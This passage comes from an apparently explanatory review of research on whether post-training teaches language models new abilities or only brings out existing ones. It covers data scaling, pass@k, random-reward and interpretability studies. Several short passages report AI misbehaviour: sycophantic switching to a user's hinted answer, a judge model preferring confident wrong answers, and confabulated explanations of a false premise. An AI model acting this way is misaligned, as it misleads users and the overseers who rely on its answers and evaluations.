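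The model also handled requests unlike its training examples. On 20 such prompts, 45% of its answers were excellent and 20% failed, compared with 50% and 12% on a general sample of 50 prompts. The model could hold a conversation even though the 1,000 training examples contained none, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at doing so.

These comparisons are less favourable than they look. The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57%. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so its loss is weak evidence about RLHF itself. And the workers judged which response they liked better, which is a poor test of whether the model had the abilities it appeared to have.

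Other work from 2023 seemed to support the hypothesis. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights, by putting a carefully designed prompt in front of the user's request. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned one 74.0%.

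The exam comparison is good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge that exams can test to GPT-4. However, multiple-choice questions leave little room for long chains of reasoning, where a model can make more mistakes and would benefit more from better habits. An average can also hide gains on some exams and losses on others. GPT-4's tuning was also light compared with what laboratories do now.

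### Gains that keep growing

If tuning only teaches a model a format, further tuning should stop helping once the model has learned it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. The tasks were mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of lookup.

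Scores (P) followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor. This can't continue forever because scores can't exceed 100%, but they had not levelled off after a hundred or a thousand examples.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data, and they tracked the total number of errors almost perfectly.

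In the most telling comparison, two copies of Llama 3 8B learned from 1,000 examples each, one from the LIMA examples and the other from worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the same responses under LIMA's own instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24%. It almost never chose a terse right answer over a chatty wrong one. The judge favoured the more accurate model on the lookup questions, so this failure doesn't occur everywhere, but it casts doubt on LIMA's original evidence, which rested on judgements of this kind.

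All of this evidence comes from training on supervised examples. It shows that post-training can keep improving reasoning well after style settles, but it doesn't show that training on preferences can do the same. If the preference labels came from a judge like that one, training on them would teach the mathematics copy to write like the LIMA copy.

A defender of the hypothesis can also reply that steady improvement doesn't prove the ability is new. The base model might already contain everything it needs for school mathematics and still take thousands of examples to use it reliably. Settling this requires defining what it means for an ability to already be "in" a model.

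### The length of the shortest program

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a target score on it. That program may be much shorter if it can use a model's weights without counting them toward its length. The paper restates the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained model.

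No one can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on it. The researchers built some programs that contain a prompt, some that contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and some that contain a set of extra weights. A program's length includes its script and any data or weights it carries, compressed where possible, but not standard software libraries. LIMA's thousand examples and Lin's prompt can therefore be compared by length, as two ways of writing a short program.

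Some of the programs are very short. Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, equivalent to about 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that their models kept improving with more data. Under this definition, that means only that a higher target score needs a longer program. Both results can be true, and the dispute becomes one about how high the score has to be and how short the program has to be.

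The researchers then compared random, pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. With the best programs they could find, a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K and the pretrained version scored 67.6%. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions, they scored 26.6% and 68.5%. So pretraining made good scores possible, but the pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. For the post-trained model, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference.

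SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, fits the hypothesis less well. The pretrained version's GSM8K score levelled off only with a program of about 50 billion bits, which is as large as the model itself. The best GSM8K score was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it, and the best IFEval score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. None of the programs brought the pretrained model up to the higher scores, even if it already had the abilities they required.

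Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training included training data for both tests, which may explain part of the change. The post-training also combined several methods, so the figures don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

A short program doesn't necessarily indicate a superficial change, because its length measures how much information was missing, not how much that information mattered. A few hundred bytes can hold the decisive idea of a proof, and a student who fails without that hint and succeeds with it has learned something substantial.

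### Solving a problem at least once

Researchers have argued most fiercely about elicitation in training with verifiable rewards, because software can check thousands of answers, which lets them measure what a model can do in many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, or about 92% for k = 256.

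Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. With one attempt at each problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

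The curves can cross if training makes a model better at some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time before training, but solves A 90% of the time and never solves B afterward. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in one of their training runs, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

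They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, and that the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, beat its base model at every k. They conclude that current training on verifiable rewards makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that new ways of reasoning have to come from elsewhere.

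The formula for the best policy does not predict the loss of problems at large k. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula can only raise the probability of a correct answer, so pass@k should never fall. The decline must therefore come from the training process. One likely cause is that the model rarely or never solves some problems during training, so nothing preserves its small chance of solving them when updates from other problems change the shared weights. The trained models' answers were also less varied, but restoring the variety recovered only part of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 considerably worse.

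Another objection is that, with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, and by that measure the trained models stay ahead for all values of k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. They also found the same crossing in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Lucky guesses therefore can't account for the whole effect, though they may well inflate it in mathematics.

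### Building new skills from old ones

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues claimed in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Their method periodically resets the reference model for the KL penalty, and repeated rounds of this kind weaken the argument from the formula.

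Experiments with artificial tasks give clearer evidence because the researchers know what the model has learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of functions that transform text strings. Reinforcement learning on problems combining two functions then taught it to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to another task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had neither effect.

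However, the training problems had to involve combining functions. Yuan and colleagues report that a model that practised only single functions got better at those but still failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks usually preserved or improved the separate skills. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that often scored above 69% on each of two skills after training but struggled with problems that needed both. Their scores stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new kind of solution.

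This is evidence against the view that broad competence emerges on its own from training on narrow skills. It doesn't support Marks's view that tuning adds isolated patches of skill either, because training in combining skills carried over to combinations that weren't in the training.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, looked for the point at which reinforcement learning starts to work. The task used five-digit strings and two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, so that 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so that 23451 becomes 53451. Each problem asked for two to four operations in sequence, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right. Qu gave copies of small models different supervised lessons and then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

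| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Solved on one attempt, before → after | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| First operation only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |

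The model trained without combined examples could carry out each operation perfectly, but it learned nothing from reinforcement learning because it never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. Gemma-3-1B, given the same training examples, also solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but afterward it solved 47.6% of them with one attempt at each. In its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, which earned it enough reward to begin learning.

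The middle rows seem to support both sides of the dispute. With 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning greatly extended what the model could solve in 64 attempts. With 300, the model could already solve most problems before reinforcement learning, which mainly made it more reliable. Qu argues that researchers disagree partly because they have studied models in different starting conditions. The experiments used very small models and an artificial task, but a separate study had a similar result. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string operations stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. After supervised practice had raised accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning added another ten points.

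The threshold comes from how the model is updated. Many laboratories use GRPO, an algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of eight.

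Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed a small model learning new procedures. They pretrained it on rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", then rewarded it for reducing a string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time exceeded that limit. In the two hardest groups, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts, while the tuned model solved problems within 16. The tuned model had learned shortcuts that merge several rules into one, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

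They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The trained model again used valid shortcuts that nobody had demonstrated, including one that the training problems never required, which it applied correctly in seven of nine cases. The design understates the base model's ability, because the base model fails partly for lack of space. Even so, the trained model has gained a procedure for replacing several steps with a single valid one, and the base model hardly ever produced complete solutions of this kind.

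Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They taught models to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both. Reinforcement learning on harder problems took the model that knew both methods to at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method suited which problem. The models that knew only one method reached only about 60% and 50%, and no new method appeared. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count longer chains of reasoning as improving an old strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues count them as a new skill, so they disagree partly about what "new" means.

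### When even random rewards help

A higher score after training doesn't show that the rewards taught the model anything about the task. In *Mirage or Method?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to sort tasks by whether a model already handled them well. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with correct, random and incorrect rewards.

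| Rewards | Qwen, mathematics (already strong) | Llama, operation puzzles (already strong) | Llama, mathematics (weak) | Qwen, logic puzzles (weak) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40.8 | 60.4 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 76.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Random | 57.5 | 69.2 | 26.8 | 10.2 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 70.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 |

The mathematics scores are from the MATH500 test and the logic scores from SynLogic. Rewards with no useful information produced more than half of the gain from correct rewards where the model was already strong. They mostly had no effect or did harm where it was weak, although random rewards raised Qwen's logic score somewhat. Correct rewards raised scores in all four columns, by far the most on the logic puzzles, where Qwen started with a score near zero.

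One explanation is that Qwen had seen the mathematics test during pretraining. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 40% of the time. But memorised tests can't explain all of the improvement, because meaningless rewards also helped on the operation puzzles, where Wu and colleagues found no such sign of memorisation.

The result explains much of the dispute. A lot of the early evidence came from Qwen models doing mathematics, where almost any training brings out what the model can already do. Yuan and colleagues likewise argue that the negative findings about pass@k hold only for tasks the base model already does fairly well on.

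### What carries over to preference tuning

These experiments used verifiable rewards rather than people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning. But RLHF shares their central mechanism, in which the model writes answers and training adjusts its probabilities according to the scores they receive. If labellers' prompts require combining skills and the scores favour answers that combine them properly, there is no obvious reason why RLHF could not teach a model to combine skills too.

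The two kinds of reward differ most when every answer is wrong. An automatic check then gives the model nothing to learn from. A reward model still ranks the answers, which may be useful if, for instance, it ranks a failed proof with a sound first half above one that is entirely nonsense. Such rankings could lead a model towards solutions it has never produced. They could equally lead it towards the wrong answer that sounds best, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment with the judges who could not see enough to tell whether an answer was right.

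A second difference is how long training can run. The argument that tuning can add new abilities relies partly on long runs and repeated rounds. A correct automatic check stays correct however long the run lasts. With a reward model, over-optimisation usually forces developers to stop before the policy has changed very much, unless they keep collecting fresh labels.

DPO partly avoids the sampling problem because it can learn from pairs of answers that another model wrote, so the policy doesn't have to sample a good answer itself. If the other model is stronger, the training partly resembles distillation, and any new ability may come more from that model's answers than from people's judgements of them.

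Wu and colleagues' use of random rewards also suggests a necessary control for claims about preference tuning. If a tuned model improves in a subject that no labeller covered, researchers could repeat the training with shuffled preference labels. If the improvement remains, the labellers' judgement did not cause it, and it probably reflects an ability that the base model already had.

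## What changes inside the network

When a tuned model correctly answers a question that its base model got wrong, tuning may have added the information, or the base model may have had it but not used it in its answers. Test scores can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can, at least partly, by recording, copying and replacing the network's internal states.

### Having information and using it

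A language model processes a prompt in several dozen layers. In each layer it computes an internal state for every token, a list of often several thousand numbers. A mechanism called attention lets each token's state include information from the states of earlier tokens. The answer comes from the last token's state after the final layer. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question, information about the text affects the answer only if attention copies it into the states of later tokens. So a model can represent something in its states without using it to answer.

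A linear probe tests whether the states contain a particular kind of information. It multiplies each number in a state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and then try the probe on new ones. If the probe works, the information is there in an easily readable form, but the model's answers may not depend on it.

Activation patching tests for that dependence. Researchers run two versions of a model on the same prompt, copy some of the states from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Model stitching is a cruder version that joins the lower layers of one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at some stage of training) to the upper layers of another. This usually produces a working model if both checkpoints come from the same base model, but the result can still be misleading. According to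 *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), a change in the upper layers may work only with the changed lower layers it was trained with.

### Who wrote this text?

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) probed six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions, and applied patching and stitching to some of them. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, along with AI-written counterparts. This task is a good test because the correct answer is known and the evidence is in the text, so the model doesn't have to remember facts.

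Laubrock compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answers "AI" and "human", and measured how well the resulting scores ranked AI texts above human ones. The measure, d′, is 0 at chance. At 1, an AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a human text in about 76% of pairs. A negative value means that human texts tend to get the higher "AI" scores. A general leaning towards "human" can't cause that, because it shifts the scores of all texts alike.

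Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers separated them much less well. With the same plain prompt, the base models scored between −0.68 and 1.64 and the post-trained models between −1.01 and 0.68. Post-training lowered the score in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across the six model families.

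Simple classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, which makes the probes' success less impressive. The models had not used ordinary clues of vocabulary and style. The decline is an average, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed it with all three prompt wordings Laubrock tried. A user would have noticed little of this, because in most conditions the model gave nearly every text the same one-word answer.

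Three of the base models had public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Most of the decline appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so preference tuning was mostly not the cause. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed within 0.04 of zero through the later stages, which included DPO. One exception was a version of OLMo 3, which got worse on the chats only at the DPO stage.

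To locate the change, Laubrock patched and stitched the base and SFT versions of two models, Apertus and OLMo 2. Halfway up Apertus's network, copying the base model's states for the text into the SFT model made almost no difference. Copying the base model's states for the question and answer cue after the text raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's own score. In the lower layers, however, the states for the text accounted for part of the difference.

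Stitching the base and SFT models together suggested that the relevant changes were in the early layers. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, the combination scored 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50, worse than either original, so some of the effect came from the mismatch between layers. The results still count against a simple version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which tuning only adjusts the format of the output at the end, because SFT had changed how the model processed the text when answering the question.

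Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to a fact in the prompt. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% multiplies an ideal judge's odds of "AI" by 16 for every text, a shift of ln 16, or 2.77, in the log odds. The base models shifted by only 6 to 51% of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, although the size depended on the wording.

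### Statements with "not"

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of only −0.88, and OLMo 2's had 0.80. SFT raised Apertus to 4.54, the highest possible score, and OLMo 2 to 3.36. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already had perfect scores. Post-training left Qwen3's score unchanged and lowered OLMo 3's somewhat.

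Laubrock found a likely reason for the failures. In the base versions of both Apertus and OLMo 2, a probe trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked false negated statements above true ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country matched, regardless of the "not". The models' answers may have depended on the same signal, though Laubrock did not check this statement by statement.

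On plain statements about a wide range of facts, post-training changed the answers much less. OLMo 2 went from 1.79 to 1.84, and a probe of its base model reached only 2.15. The model was limited mainly by how much it knew about these facts, so using that knowledge better could help only a little.

This explains how tuning can have a large effect while adding very little knowledge. If a model ranks answers using the right internal signal but with the sign reversed, correcting the sign takes a single bit of information and makes every wrong ranking right. Real repairs are messier, but they can also have large effects, because one change in how a model uses its internal states applies to every question that relies on them. This explanation also fits the finding by Vergara-Browne and colleagues that a very short program can greatly raise a pretrained model's score.

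But changes to a model's knowledge can't always be cleanly separated from changes to how it uses that knowledge. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's layer 12 states for the statement into the base model produced 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could use these states correctly, so SFT had changed how the model encoded the negated statement. In Apertus, the same kind of copying never produced more than 23% of the repair.

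### Two thousand labelled judgements

OLMo 2's SFT data may explain why post-training helped with one kind of judgement and harmed another. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations for set phrases and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Such a search can miss examples, and a correlation across two kinds of judgement is weak evidence, so Laubrock ran an experiment.

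He fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 7B base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and also trained most of them on 1,994 judgements of German news texts. Some copies got correct labels for who had written each text, some got random labels, and some got labels that followed a stereotype, with the more formal texts marked as AI-written. Another group judged the topic of each text instead. The table gives d′ for authorship, averaged over three runs.

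| Extra judgements in training | New texts from the same news source | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

With correct labels, the model ranked about 94% of the local newspaper pairs and 84% of the textbook pairs correctly. The AI texts in both sets came from different models than those in the training data, and the textbook summaries were also a different genre. On the chats, it ranked about 34% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The stereotype helped on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal.

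Probes found almost as much information about who had written the chats after this training as before it (a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42), but the model had started to use the wrong part of that information. To test this, Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the untouched base model and applied it to the chats, which it ranked in the wrong order. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. A word-counting classifier trained on the same news texts reached a correlation of 0.32 with the answers of the correctly trained models. The correct labels had therefore tied the models' answers to a signal for AI-written news that the base model already contained, and the models also used that signal on chats, where it was misleading.

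This result fits neither side of the dispute well. Training on labelled news texts improved judgements of textbook summaries, so the labels helped with more than the cases they covered. But judgements of the chats did not improve, so the labels had not taught a general skill of recognising AI text. As in the earlier example of length and correctness, the training data could not show which features would remain reliable elsewhere. Every label in the successful condition was correct, so more careful labelling of the same news texts could not have prevented the reversal, though labelled chats might have.

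However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about preference tuning, because the model learned to produce the correct word from supervised labels, not from comparisons between answers. It also didn't reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's official SFT, which used about 47 times as many conversations and updated all the weights. It is still unknown why the official SFT caused that decline.

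### Old mechanisms and new features

Other comparisons of base and tuned models mostly find that tuning builds on what the model learned in pretraining. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads a list of what seven boxes contain ("The apple is in Box F…") and then has to say what is in one of them. The base model got 66% right, and 72 of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, were enough on their own to match that score. A version fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82% right, and the same 72 heads alone reached 73%.

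Copying the output of one group of heads from the arithmetic model into the base model raised the base model's performance to the tuned model's level. The arithmetic model's full mechanism was larger, with 175 heads, but the added heads performed the same functions as the old ones. Supervised training on sums had therefore strengthened and extended a mechanism for keeping track of objects, which is a clear case of transfer. However, this is one task in one small model, and Prakash and colleagues say more cases are needed to know how typical it is.

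In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for features that exist only in a tuned model. They used crosscoders, which describe the internal states of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature ideally matches a recognisable concept. Most of the 3,176 features that an earlier crosscoder design had marked as unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B turned out to be in its base model too.

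An improved design did find features specific to the chat model. Some respond when a user states something false or asks about the model's own feelings, and others respond to different kinds of requests the model refuses. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) similarly found that exchanging the stored states of earlier tokens could transfer a fine-tuned behaviour to a base model or remove it from the tuned one.

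Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that is now active in different circumstances, so these features don't prove that tuning creates something new. The argument about elicitation depends on that distinction.

### Inside preference-tuned models

There are fewer studies of preference tuning itself. In an early one, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, with 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the weights hardly changed. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words were still there, but small changes across earlier layers made prompts activate them less. Because DPO had bypassed this ability without removing it, the researchers were able to restore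 the toxic behaviour.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, corrected part of this account. In four models, they changed the activity of only the toxic neurons to match its level after DPO. This produced between 2.5 and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the network's other neurons. About half of these moved towards toxicity and half away from it, with a small net effect away from toxicity. So even when developers target a single fault, the change is spread across the network. This does not establish how much other behaviour changes, though both studies found only modest changes in general measures of language quality.

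Preference-tuning methods also differ in what they do to a network. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six of these methods to three small models and used probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. DPO made the probes less accurate in two of the three models. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF, left their accuracy about the same. Yet the DPO and PPO versions of those two models got similar scores on a general test of chat answers, so a change in probe accuracy need not come with a change in behaviour. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment did not measure what that first round of post-training had changed.

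Sycophancy shows how hard it is to assign a behaviour to one stage of training. Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to people's preference for agreement. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines a simple form of it, in which a model drops a correct answer because the prompt includes a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models tested, resetting eight attention heads undid 69 to 92% of these switches. The heads were in place before post-training, and most base models followed such hints in plain text.

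In chat format, the base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing misleading hints, made it follow hints as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. A final stage of training on verifiable rewards, after DPO, strengthened the effect of the hints in 12 of 13 tests. Neither the fine-tuning nor this final stage rewarded agreement. But when Gupta and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions plain text instead of chat format, four of six models followed hints less often after tuning. The heads they identified also played only a modest part in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions, so the flattery that users saw in GPT-4o may have arisen in another way.

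## How far gains carry to new tasks, subjects and languages

Studies of a network's internal states can explain how a change might spread. To measure how far it spreads, researchers run a simpler experiment, tuning a model on one kind of request and testing it on another. If preference tuning helps only on the kinds of request labellers have judged, the improvement should disappear on the new kind.

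### New labellers, code and French

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its own labellers. They hired a second group of labellers who produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. They also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the fifth group. The original labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models could hardly have done better.

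The main comparisons used prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. But these customers used the same product for the same sorts of work, so the tests covered new people and wording more than new tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues tested code and other languages informally, with too few examples to establish how often this kind of transfer happens. They chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, though they did not pick the best outputs, and they did not count successes. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. However, GPT-3 answered the question about the list in about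 half its attempts, and InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of other tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the RLHF stage.

InstructGPT also handled false premises badly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises, and they proposed collecting prompts designed to expose the problem. Their proposal is close to the patching that Marks describes.

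### Supervised and preference tuning compared

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on inputs that neither had covered. For summarisation, they trained LLaMA 7B on Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, and tested it on news articles. For instruction following, they took existing versions of LLaMA 7B trained on machine-generated instructions. They tested these on new instructions of the same kind, a mixture from other datasets, and instructions with several steps that often built on one another. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference answer.

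RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but in summarisation both methods' scores fell by about the same amount from Reddit posts to news articles. Kirk and colleagues concluded that neither method generalised particularly better on that task. On instructions with several steps, RLHF's scores fell much less than SFT's.

The gain from preference tuning can carry over completely even if the SFT and RLHF models' scores fall equally on new inputs. Suppose the SFT model scores 40 on Reddit posts and 20 on news, and the RLHF model scores 60 and 40. Both lose 20 points, but the RLHF model is still 20 points ahead on news. The size of the fall measures how much harder the new inputs are for a model. Testing whether the gain carried over requires comparing the two models on the new inputs.

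Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Its performance fell about as much as that of SFT alone when news articles replaced the posts. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and human judges also agreed with one another less on news summaries. So most of the loss probably came from the SFT model rather than the reward model.

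The study used models that are small by today's standards. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the RLHF models learned from preference data that the SFT models never received. But the RLHF models kept an advantage on news, which suggests that labels about Reddit posts helped with more than Reddit posts.

RLHF also made the outputs less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and found that the RLHF model's summaries of a given text were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Summaries of different texts also became slightly more alike. A stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model did not restore the variety and made the summaries worse. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based tuning have different effects on the variety of a model's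 next-token predictions and of its finished outputs, so supervised tuning matters too.

### Five ways of using preferences

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) extended this work to five preference-tuning methods and two newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The methods were DPO; PPO and GRPO, which both train on a reward model's scores; KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable; and ORPO, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and move away from the rejected one.

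They set up three tests, each with a change of area:

- summaries of Reddit posts, then of news articles
- answers to questions on a Reddit forum for engineers, then on one for cooks
- responses to requests about cybercrime, then about violence and physical harm

For the first two, a small version of GPT-5 compared each output with a human-written one, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model won. For the third, the score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe.

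The summarisation results for Llama show how much depends on the measure. Every model in this table learned only from Reddit posts.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gain on news over SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 22.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 23.6 |
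| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 22.7 |

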